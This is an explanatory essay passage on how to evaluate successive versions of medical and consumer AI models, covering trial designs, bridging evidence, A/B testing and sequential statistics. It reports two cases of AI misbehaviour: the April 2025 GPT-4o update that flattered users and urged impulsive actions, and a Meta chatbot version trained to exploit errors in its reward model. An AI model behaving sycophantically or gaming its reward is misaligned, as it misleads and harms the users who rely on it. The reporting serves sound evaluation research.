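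The combination is equivalent to adding about 333 controls and narrows the margin of error from roughly 4.1 points to 3.8, but it requires assuming that time affects every arm equally. AI can easily break that assumption. Suppose the vendor changes a filter and the old version rises only from 62% to 64%. The model then estimates that usual care also improved by 2 points, to 62%. Giving this estimate a quarter of the weight and the true 66% three-quarters produces a control rate of 65%. The fault in the old version's arm therefore raises the new version's estimated gain from 4 points to 5.

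Other methods let the trend change more flexibly. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) cites the Bayesian time machine, which divides the trial into short periods and assumes that neighbouring periods are similar. It suits gradual improvement better than a sudden jump, such as one caused by the release of a much better free chatbot. Trialists can also reweight the early controls so that their age and illness match those of later patients. This corrects for a change in who enrols, but it wouldn't help in the example, where the staff changed.

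Ferreyro and colleagues recommend comparing arms that join later only with concurrent controls. For AI versions, this seems right for the main result, because including earlier controls with a statistical adjustment adds little precision and depends on the old arms staying stable. Adjusted estimates can still serve as a check. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing data from patients in earlier trials, which also requires that the new model would have led to comparable decisions and outcomes for those patients.

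The same reasoning favours keeping two versions open at the same time for a while. If a hospital moves everybody from version 1.0 to 1.1 in June, analysts have to estimate what would have happened if it had kept 1.0. Fosset and colleagues suggest the parametric g-formula, which models how patients' conditions and outcomes develop and then simulates them under each version. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model and the recorded data. Randomly assigning patients to 1.0 or 1.1 for a few months would allow the same comparison with far fewer assumptions.

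### Outcomes that arrive after the version has gone

Adaptive rules work only if results arrive while trialists can still act on them. Granholm and colleagues cite a suggestion that follow-up should last less than a quarter of the enrolment period. By that standard, the blood-pressure trial, with six months of follow-up, would have to enrol for more than two years. GPT-5.1 came out 14 weeks after GPT-5. An arm open for 14 weeks would need an outcome measurable in less than three and a half weeks.

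At 50 recruits a week, an arm enrolls 1,300 people before its first six-month result is available. An arm that closes after 14 weeks has enrolled only 700, enough to detect a gain of about 7 points but not the 4 points the trial was designed to detect. Trialists can base adaptations on an earlier measure, perhaps blood pressure after three weeks, if it predicts the six-month result well. They can also recruit more clinics, or keep each version's arm open for longer than the vendor recommends.

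Vendors may prevent that last option. If a vendor gives six months' notice before shutting down a model, the trialists could close the arm to new patients on the day of the announcement, and the last patient would just about complete follow-up. A vendor that withdraws a model for safety reasons may give much less notice. The analysts shouldn't then treat the closure as a neutral scheduling decision, because the reason for the withdrawal is evidence about the version.

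Withdrawing a version is a bigger problem if it was the control. In Mahar and colleagues' example, a winning arm replaces the original control. This makes sense for a drug that stays on the market, but a winning AI version may be withdrawn within a year. An open-weight model, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers, would be a more durable control if its answers are good enough to offer patients.

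### Clinicians who carry habits between arms

A doctor who treats patients in several arms may learn from one and apply the lesson in another. If the assistant keeps suggesting that patients measure their blood pressure at home, she may start suggesting it to control patients too. If those patients then do better, the trial underestimates what the assistant adds. Comparisons between versions have the same problem, because a doctor who has learned to distrust one version may ignore good advice from the next.

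One remedy is a cluster trial, which randomises whole clinics or wards. Patients in the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. Statisticians multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures how alike they are. With 100 patients per clinic and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 2.98, and the 2,300 people per arm become about 6,850, or 69 clinics. Three versions and a control would need 276 clinics at once, and few health systems could add another 69 for each new model.

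EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, randomises clinic days instead. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. On some days two experts read the images as usual. On others the AI either looks for cancers that the first expert missed or sorts the images by risk beforehand. This design needs far fewer centres, but the same experts may read images with AI on Monday and without it on Tuesday, so habits can still carry over from one day to the next.

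Each EDITH centre gets one randomly allocated AI tool, and enrolment runs from May 2026 to November 2028. The registration doesn't specify what happens if a vendor updates its software in that time. Near the end, the researchers will also run the participating vendors' systems on stored mammograms from the trial. This will compare the systems' accuracy but not their effect on care.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the intervention, and the sites switch to it one after another in random order. The analysis compares each site with its own past and with sites that haven't switched yet. Fosset and colleagues cite a trial by Manz and colleagues, in which mortality predictions combined with prompts to clinicians led to more conversations with high-risk cancer patients about their goals of care. The design suits hospitals that insist on getting the tool eventually, but it works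 less well for a series of versions. If a new version appears halfway through, the late sites start on it directly, and by the end no site without AI is left for comparison.

### Ten versions and one control group

Each new arm adds another chance of wrongly concluding that a useless version works. If ten useless versions are each compared with usual care at a 5% false-positive rate, and the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. When versions share a control group, these errors tend to occur together. If the control patients do badly by chance one winter, every version being tested at the time looks better than it is.

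Cutting the risk to 0.5% per version would bring the total back to about 5%, but would raise the blood-pressure trial from 2,300 to 3,900 people per arm. The need for this correction is debatable, since nobody applies it across ten separate trials of ten drugs. The case for it is stronger with successive versions of one product, because a vendor could otherwise keep submitting versions until one passed by luck.

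The trialists also don't know how many versions will come. They could allow a 2.5% risk of a false positive for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But then the latest versions, which may well be the best, would need the most patients to show that they work.

### Who may add an arm, and what it costs

If vendors could choose when their versions entered a trial, they would have reason to hold back weak ones. In CESAR, vendors could only apply. Cochrane scored the tools against predefined criteria, members of an advisory group independently ranked the seven remaining tools, and the top two entered the study. Cochrane says the other five are in a queue in case the first two fall short. The study still has a tie to one vendor. The study's leader, Gartlehner, is affiliated with RTI International, which bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024.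 Gartlehner disclosed this and reports no personal relationship with either company.

A queue suits competing products better than versions of one product, because a version that waits six months may be obsolete by the time it enters the trial. Under the master protocol, any successor could instead enter automatically once it passes a fixed set of safety tests, unless a committee independent of the vendor refuses it.

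Speed would still be a problem. Mahar and colleagues warn that simulating a platform trial can take many months during design, and that the statisticians have to update the simulations when the protocol changes. New interventions need ethics approval and staff training. The trial also needs several committees and a dedicated team of statisticians, so it costs much more to set up than a conventional trial. That expense makes sense only if the trial will answer enough questions, so a single clinic, or a school that can manage only a small trial, couldn't justify it.

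A health service might run a platform trial of AI systems. The UK government's *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening* announces a cloud system on which hospitals could test several AI tools at once. The government expects it to take about two years to build. The price is £6 million, according to the headline of Digital Health's *NHSE to launch £6m AI research screening platform*. The system would provide much of the technical infrastructure for a platform trial, but someone would still have to write the protocol and decide which versions to randomise.

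### Harms the main outcome leaves out

In the simulations that Granholm and colleagues describe, a single outcome guides all the adaptations. If that outcome is controlled blood pressure, the trialists might promote a version that achieves it by pushing patients towards too much medication, even if more of them then faint and fall. To prevent this, the protocol has to include falls as an outcome with a separate stopping rule.

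Some harms are too rare for an arm of this size to detect, such as a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. Adaptive features can make detection harder. An arm that succeeds early has treated few people, and response-adaptive randomisation assigns fewer patients to the weaker arms, so the trialists learn less about what was wrong with them. Subgroups provide even less data. If a fifth of the 700 people in a 14-week arm are over 70, the safety check for that group includes only 140 patients.

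Harms that affect every arm equally don't show up in the comparison, however large the trial. If doctors who use the assistant on half their patients gradually lose the skill of working without it, their control patients get worse care too, and the difference between the arms may stay the same. Trialists could detect this only by including clinics that never use the assistant or by testing how well the doctors work without it.

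Other harms appear only after the software has been replaced. EDITH will count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings and include some that the readers missed, but its main analysis will come before those data are available. For women who enrol in late 2028, three years of follow-up will end in late 2031. By then, the centres may have replaced the AI several times since it read those women's mammograms.

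## Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Bridging evidence is data showing that results for an old version of a product apply to a new one. It is easiest to get for models that output only a label, such as "high risk".

### Patients whom both models would flag

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* proposes a trial design called BRIDGE for models that sort people by risk. Such a model affects patients only through the care that follows from its risk label. For example, if it flags a woman's mammogram as high risk, she gets an extra MRI scan, which may find a cancer early. The scan works the same way whichever model led to it. Unlike a new drug, a new model can also be applied to patients from a finished trial, because researchers can run it on their stored mammograms.

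Suppose a group of hospitals has randomised 10,000 women flagged by the old model, half to an MRI and half to usual screening. The scans caught 10 extra cancers early per 1,000 women. The hospitals then run the new model on the same mammograms, and it flags 6,000 of the 10,000. The results of those 6,000 women count towards the new trial, and chance still decided which of them got a scan. The hospitals set aside the other 4,000 and recruit 4,000 women whom only the new model flags. If scans catch 10 extra cancers per 1,000 in the reused group but only 5 per 1,000 among the new recruits, the estimate for the new model is

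0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

Applying the old result unchanged would have overstated the benefit by a quarter.

The saving depends on how often the two models agree. The researchers measured this with real patient data in three fields. They took the 5% of cases that the newer model rated riskiest and counted how many were also in the older model's top 5%.

| Newer model | Older model | Overlap |
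|---|---|---|
| Mirai (breast cancer) | ImgOnly DL, with the same aim | 46.6% |
| Mirai (breast cancer) | AI-Density, trained to copy radiologists' ratings of breast density | 2.5% |
| S4-ECG (heart events) | ResNet, with the same aim | 49.6% |
| S4-ECG (heart events) | SEER, trained to predict long-term deaths | 14.2% |
| GRU-Full (sepsis) | GRU-Dynamic, the same kind of network with fewer inputs | 64.8% |
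| GRU-Full (sepsis) | LSTM-Full, a different network with the same inputs | 52.3% |

Two unrelated models would share 5% of their flagged groups by chance, so AI-Density is useless as a predecessor to Mirai, even though the same team built both. Even with the best pair, more than a third of the flagged group would have to be newly recruited.

The researchers then simulated a trial of Mirai, assuming that 2% of flagged women would develop cancer and that MRI would cut advanced cancers by 30%. A conventional trial would need 20,392 women. If a trial of ImgOnly DL had already been completed, the new trial could reuse 9,503 records, or 46.6% of the total. That would avoid 1,901 scans at $1,500 each, saving about $2.85 million. These estimates use a real overlap, but both trials are hypothetical.

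Reused patients can stand in for new ones only if the two trials have similar patients and entry rules, define the outcome the same way, and use the same intervention after a flag. Staff must also follow both models' recommendations equally. Any of these can change between trials. If doctors have started offering high-risk women tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, fewer of them will develop cancer, leaving fewer cancers for the scans to detect. New scanners can also make the old images unrepresentative, and if the old trial enrolled few women from minorities, the new one will have the same gap.

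Reused records also carry over any luck in the first trial's results. Hospitals are more likely to test a successor to a model that did well, and good results are often partly due to chance, so the estimate for the successor may start out too high.

### The same output from a different model

In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) allow for staff responding differently to the same alert from different models. Staff may ignore good advice from a model they distrust, so in this analysis a patient's outcome depends on both the alert and the model's overall accuracy. They calculate a lower and an upper bound for the new model's effect instead of a single estimate.

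If a new model gives a patient the same alert as a less accurate model in the trial, the outcome in the trial is a lower bound on the outcome with the new model. This assumes that higher accuracy never makes the same alert less useful. If no model in the trial gave the same output for similar patients, the outcome could be anything from the worst possible to the best. If the outcome is survival and this applies to 10% of patients, that group alone adds 10 percentage points to the gap between the bounds on the overall survival rate.

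Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in one trial, partly because this lets researchers test the assumption. It is false if patients for whom two models gave the same output did worse under the more accurate model.

They also use a simulation to show that better accuracy alone does not justify an update. With the values they chose, about 48% of patients would survive under a model that was right 62.5% of the time, compared with about 71% under one that was right 47.5% of the time. The more accurate model raised alerts for obvious cases, where an alert helped little. They built the example to make this point, so it shows only that such a reversal can happen.

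Both methods fail for open-ended text. A risk model has two possible outputs, but a chatbot can word its advice in countless ways, and even a single version rarely gives exactly the same reply twice. If none of the new version's replies match those in the trial, there are no records to reuse, and the bounds on survival run from 0% to 100%.

A deployer could sort both versions' replies into a few categories, such as "go to hospital now", "see a doctor this week" and "manage at home", and check whether the categories match. This assumes the wording has no effect on patients, who may well ignore advice that sounds hesitant. In a conversation, the first reply also changes what the patient types next, so after a few turns the two versions are responding to different messages.

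Versions can also disagree often when choosing from a short list. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading, from 0 to 3, how relevant a passage was to a search, and compared the results with human grades. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, 28.0% of grades went from right to wrong. The paper describes this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points from about 58%, so the figure only fits as a share of all grades. GPT-5 Mini therefore misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

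In another model family, the step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3%. An update can also raise average accuracy while reversing many individual grades. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, yet 5.7% of grades went from right to wrong. The loss also depends on the prompt. With a more complex scoring scheme, the loss between the two GPT models fell from 28.0% to 11.5%, but the loss between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash rose from 4.8% to 11.5%.

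Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found something similar when models scored research proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced 3.1, 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% dropped out of that group. The 41% that stayed is not far above the 30% expected by chance.

### A four-week trial of an AI tutor

A deployer that can't match the outputs of two versions can repeat the trial if it is short. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) ran short trials of Medly, an AI tutor for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Teachers conducted the trials in parallel in biology, chemistry and physics, using a platform that handled the randomisation and analysis. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 took a test and were randomly assigned either four weekly half-hour activities on Medly or the same amount of revision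 by other means. Some of the comparison group used other digital tools, such as BBC Bitesize, so the trials measured what Medly adds over ordinary revision.

On a second test, marked out of 35, the Medly group averaged 13.95 and the comparison group 11.39, after adjustment for scores on the first test. The gap is 0.33 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.48). The estimates were 0.31 in physics, 0.32 in chemistry and 0.52 in biology, but the intervals overlap so much that the effect may not differ between subjects.

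Harrison and colleagues call this a provisional signal, which seems right. Only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test took the second, and the comparison group lost more pupils (33.2%) than the Medly group (27.7%). If the missing comparison pupils were mostly strong ones, the reported gap between the groups' results is too large. AI marked the answers and the pupils' own teachers checked the marking. There was no independent marker who didn't know which group each pupil was in. Medly also paid for the evaluation.

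Harrison and colleagues propose repeating such trials with new pupils, schools and versions, and adding each estimate to a growing collection. Researchers could then study how much the effect varies as the tutor changes. Harrison and colleagues expect some parts of a tutor to last longer than others. The underlying model may change within months, while functions such as practice that adapts to the pupil change more slowly, and the teaching aim more slowly still. Evidence about the slower parts might carry over to new versions, but only if researchers record what changed for each trial. The paper includes a call for such records but doesn't name the language models behind Medly.

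Small trials are also poor at detecting a decline. A repeat of the same size would have a similar margin of error, about 0.15, so the margin on the difference between the two trials would be about 0.21 (√2 × 0.15). A new version that helped only half as much could therefore go unnoticed.

### Versions that share information

Researchers can get more from small trials with a hierarchical model, which Harrison and colleagues suggest as a later step. It assumes that each version has its own true effect and that these effects scatter around a common average. The estimate for the newest version is then a compromise between its own trial and the average of the others:

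estimate = w × (its own result) + (1 − w) × (average of the others), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the new trial, a measure of how much its result could vary by chance, and τ is the typical spread of the true effects. If past versions differed little, τ is small and the average gets most of the weight. If the new trial is large, s is small and the new result gets most of the weight.

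Suppose earlier versions of a tutor had an average effect of 0.33 with a τ of 0.10, and a small trial of the latest version estimates an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.10. The two get equal weight, so the combined estimate is 0.19. The interval from the new trial alone runs from −0.15 to 0.25, so the tutor may not help at all. With the borrowed information, the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.33, which looks like a clear benefit.

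This improves the estimate if the low result was bad luck, but if the update broke the tutor, data from the older versions will mask the fault. The method assumes that, before the trial, nobody had reason to expect this version to differ from the others more than they differ from one another. A switch to another foundation model is such a reason. Statisticians can allow for outliers by assuming a distribution with heavier tails, so that a result far from the average is pulled toward it less. They can also specify in advance which changes start a new family of versions. Neither remedy helps much with only three or four earlier versions, because the estimate of τ is then close to a guess.

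The October 2026 dispute over the meta-analysis that pooled "GPT-4" results was about a similar assumption. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and pooled eight on screening for conditions such as depression, anxiety and suicide risk. From four estimates labelled "GPT-4", they calculated a sensitivity of 83%, meaning that the model picked out 83% of the people who had the condition, with a confidence interval of 38% to 97%. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, was 2% to 100%.

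Zhang pointed out that a study reporting only "ChatGPT" can't be matched to a specific model. He asked for the version and test date of each pooled study, and for a reanalysis without the studies that gave no version. He also wanted the abstract to say that nobody had formally tested its ranking of GPT-4 above older models. He noted that when a study omits the version, its publication date at least rules out later snapshots.

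Johnson and colleagues replied that they had collected versions and dates and listed them in an appendix with the gaps marked. They described the 83% as an average over closely related models and agreed that the ranking was only descriptive. They wrote that differences between studies could equally come from the prompts, patients or tasks, and that the usual measure of heterogeneity can't separate these causes, but they didn't provide the reanalysis.

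Zhang is right that a clinic can't buy the pooled average. But better version labels wouldn't have made that average useful, because the four estimates also differ in their patients and methods, so they can't isolate the effect of a snapshot. The prediction interval had already shown that the average is almost no help in predicting how the model would do in a new clinic.

### Committing to a test before the next model exists

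Researchers can also plan to take their result from a model that hasn't come out yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for instance to classify food diaries. The aim is to prevent p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives the desired result. Preregistration, or committing publicly to an analysis in advance, normally prevents this because the data don't exist yet. But with an existing language model, a researcher can try dozens of prompts first and then register the one that worked.

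Under the proposal, researchers finalize their method using current models. They then register the prompts, settings, analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether false findings on one model recur on the next. They used two questions where the true effect was zero: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and whether diaries showed people eating less on the second of two ordinary days. They ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). In their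 own preregistered experiment, 6 of 7 false findings disappeared on the next model. The median wait for an eligible release was about ten days.

Each test used only 100 items, so a model could easily reach 53% by chance. Of the 184 usable diary results, 44 (24%) crossed that threshold. Among those whose configuration had crossed it on the previous model, the figure was 27%, so a configuration that had "worked" once was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next model. That is good for the protocol, although it suggests that many of the false findings came from luck rather than clever prompts. Real effects held up across a change of model about as well as they did in a second measurement with the same model.

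A deployer could adapt the idea to updates by fixing its test cases and pass mark before the next version arrives. Nobody could then choose tests to make the update look good, but passing would still not show that patients or pupils benefit.

### When both the model and the patients change

Fixed test cases become outdated as patients and equipment change. If a hospital replaces them at the same time as the model, it can't tell which replacement changed the score. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), separate the two by running each model on each set of data. With invented scores, where 1 is perfect:

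| | Last year's patients | This year's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| New model | 0.76 | 0.78 |

On this year's patients, the new model scores 0.78 and the old one 0.70, so the update helped. This difference, 0.08, is called learning. Comparing each model only on its own year's patients would make the update look harmful, because the score falls from 0.80 to 0.78. Potential is the old model's drop between the two years, 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, which is what the hospital would have lost by keeping it. Retention is the new model's score on earlier data, here 0.76. With several earlier datasets, it is an average that gives recent ones more weight. The new model does slightly worse than the old one on last year's patients, which matters if the hospital still sees patients like them.

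Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on chest X-rays while gradually changing the mix of sources and equipment. In one experiment, they let each update change only the model's last layer. Learning then fell short of potential at every step, and performance declined even though retention stayed fairly stable. The measures correctly showed that the model couldn't adapt, rather than that it was forgetting.

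A language model may lose an ability that a training update was not meant to change. *Knowing When Not to Reuse* (2026) audits 24 narrow training updates. Eleven improved the skill they targeted, but only three of those also improved both measures of retention. One update raised the model's score on writing database queries by 2.25 points and lowered its score on following instructions by about 20.

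Learning and potential both require running the old model on new patients. If the vendor retires that model on the day it releases the new one, the deployer can't calculate either.

### Flu strains and altered biological medicines

Flu vaccines have changed regularly for decades without a new efficacy trial for each year's version. In March 2026, the FDA's advisers agreed that all three strains in the vaccine needed to change for the 2026–27 season, according to an FDA meeting summary. Manufacturers make these changes through what the FDA calls strain change supplements to their existing licences.

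Evidence from one year's flu vaccine can reasonably carry over to the next because of how the vaccine works. It prompts the body to produce antibodies against proteins on the surface of the virus. A yearly update replaces the strain and keeps the rest of the manufacturing method, and protection is better when the vaccine closely matches the strains in circulation, according to FDA's *Seasonal Information for Influenza Virus Vaccine*. Scientists can also measure the antibodies. Under FDA's *Guidance for Industry*, companies can use antibody comparisons with a licensed vaccine to extend a new vaccine's use to groups outside the main efficacy study. The licensed vaccine must have evidence of clinical effectiveness, so the antibody comparison relies on earlier studies of actual illness.

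In early 2026, the US health department was reportedly considering placebo trials for yearly vaccine updates too. The Alliance for Aging Research, an advocacy group, objected in *VRBPAC Written Comments 3.11.2026* (2026) that these trials would delay vaccines and expose participants to preventable harm, since the underlying vaccine stays the same. This is a good argument for releasing an update without a trial, but it doesn't show how well the update will work. ContagionLive (2026) reported preliminary effectiveness of 30% to 41% in people aged 65 and over, lower than in previous seasons for unknown reasons. Officials know about the drop only because they measure effectiveness every season.

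Manufacturers of biological medicines, which are made in living cells, face a similar problem when they change their production process. Under the international guideline ICH Q5E, they compare the product before and after the change. The two versions must be highly similar, and existing knowledge must be good enough to predict that any differences won't affect safety or efficacy. If laboratory tests leave doubt, the manufacturer may have to add animal or human studies. The approach works because the manufacturer is trying to make the same molecule and often knows which of its features affect patients.

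The closest AI equivalent is the flag in a BRIDGE trial. Doctors understand how a flag leads to a scan and a scan to an earlier diagnosis, and researchers can check for each patient whether two models agree. General language models have no comparable link. Retraining can change any answer, and nobody has a list of measurable features that reliably predicts what a new version will do for patients. A regulator can approve a change plan in advance that requires updates to pass certain tests, and a developer can replay old conversations to forecast misbehaviour. Neither method shows that a version with similar test results will have the same benefit.

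Test scores could be used the way antibody levels are if researchers showed that versions with better scores also produced better outcomes. That would take trials of many versions, all scored on the same fixed test. Repeated trials like those of the GCSE tutor could supply the data, but with a margin of error of 0.15 on each result, the first few trials would reveal only a very strong relationship.

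## Continuous A/B testing by the companies that run the models

A company that runs a chatbot can randomly assign its users to the old or new version and compare what they do, which engineers call an A/B test. It therefore needn't infer the new version's effect from trials of the old one. Microsoft runs about 100,000 A/B tests a year across its products, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. By comparison, Ko and colleagues' review of medical trials of generative AI covered 73.

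### How a live test works

Meta has described its tests of the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. As Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CharacterFlywheel*, the company typically gave a new version to a random 10% of traffic, kept another 10% on the current version, and compared the two groups after seven days. It judged success by two primary metrics. "Breadth" measures how regularly people used the characters during the week, and "depth" measures how much they used them, among those who used them at all. For each metric,

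lift = (average with the new version ÷ average with the current version) − 1

Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed between July 2024 and April 2025 had a positive lift, of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 12 was the exception. Before its release, a model that predicts which replies people will prefer had favoured it in 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Meta's engineers had trained version 12 so heavily to score well on the prediction model that it exploited the model's mistakes, and the live test revealed this within a week.

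Large companies can also detect very small effects. With a million users per arm, the formula for the blood-pressure trial gives a detectable difference of about 0.2 percentage points.

Depth can mislead however many users are tested, because the version being tested can affect who counts as a user. Suppose half of the users chat for 10 minutes a week and the other half for 30, an average of 20. A version that drove away all the light users would raise depth by 50% even though nobody chatted for longer, and Meta would notice only because breadth would fall.

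### Guardrails and holdouts

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse while the primary metric improves. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes tests of a programming assistant in which engineers set a target before each experiment. They also tracked how many suggestions programmers accepted, dismissed or ignored, in case the model met the target by making less useful suggestions or interrupting people more often.

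*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives a stricter rule for guardrails than "no significant deterioration". A small test can easily miss a real deterioration, so the company should also show non-inferiority, meaning that the data rule out a worsening larger than a margin it chose in advance. This takes a bigger test, especially with many guardrails. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all (0.8¹⁰).

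After a good result, the company usually gives the new version to more and more users, and stops if something goes wrong. It may also keep a small random group on the old version for months, as a long-term holdout. Without a holdout, each test compares a version only with the one before it. If eight updates in a row each worsen a guardrail metric by half a point, and the allowed margin is one point, every update passes and the metric ends up four points worse. Comparing current users with a holdout that stayed on the first version would show the full decline.

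*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) notes that companies often can't keep a holdout group on an old model, because of the maintenance cost and because their users would have inconsistent experiences. The engineers who worked on Copilot also didn't directly compare their final system with the original.

### Looking at the results every day

A dashboard shows the results of an A/B test from the first day, so it is tempting to stop as soon as the difference becomes significant. Random fluctuations can push the difference over the threshold for a while even when the versions are equally good, and each look is another chance to catch it there. Pocock (1978) calculated the size of the problem for cancer trials in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*:

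| Planned looks | Chance of a false positive if each look uses the 5% level | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Checking one test ten times is less likely to produce a false positive than running ten separate tests, because the checks share much of their data, but with unlimited checks the chance of a false positive approaches 100%. Choosing among metrics also makes false positives more likely. In simulations from *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), stopping at the first significant result in five checks produced a false positive rate of up to 14.2%, and reporting the best of three metrics produced a rate of up to 14.4%.

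Pocock's correction works if the company fixes the number of looks in advance, which is difficult when dozens of people can open the dashboard. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) therefore proposed statistics that stay valid no matter when or why someone stops the test. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect at one planned look. One alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals recalculated as data arrive, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect.

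A confidence sequence gives a wider interval than the conventional method. An ordinary interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes the formula that the software company Adobe uses, which extends the interval by at least about 3.0 standard errors either side. A test therefore needs two to three times as many users for the same power. Among 2,089 real tests on Adobe's platform, 901 were significant by the conventional method with continuous monitoring, but 308 of those were not significant with a confidence sequence. Some of the 308 effects may be real, since confidence sequences also miss more true effects.

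### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

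OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

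The company's review process had several parts:

- offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality
- "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves
- safety tests that could block a launch, mostly about malicious users, with others on high-stakes topics such as suicide
- for the most capable models, tests for severe risks such as help with bioweapons, and attempts by insiders and outsiders to make the model misbehave
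- a small A/B test that compared thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use

The offline tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and report that engineers had narrowed many candidates down to a handful for A/B testing. The winner, known internally as HH, gave answers that users preferred and made them more likely to return each day.

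Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, but employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The release process included no test for it, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company weighed good metrics against the testers' doubts and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

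Users complained immediately. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

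Neither account suggests a problem with the randomisation. The users who got HH probably did prefer it, and the test measured that correctly. But OpenAI treated approval as evidence that the model was good for people, and did not measure sycophancy. It also used thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as a metric in the test. A version trained to get thumbs-up should get more of them, so a good score on that metric was weak evidence of anything else. A larger test or a confidence sequence would have made the estimate of approval more precise, but still would not have measured sycophancy.

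The comparison group was also a problem. HH had probably competed against GG, the late-March version that OpenAI rolled back to. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included GG. An A/B test with a sycophancy metric could have shown that HH was more sycophantic than GG, but not that GG was already too sycophantic.

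### Why users approve of the worse advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (October 2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. People who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to take steps such as apologising. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the two models by user ratings or willingness to return would have picked the sycophantic one.

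After a single conversation, participants reported only what they intended to do, so Cheng and colleagues can't say how many relationships suffered. Still, the same random assignment produced both the harm and the approval, which makes this much stronger evidence than complaints about one update.

### Whether practice changed

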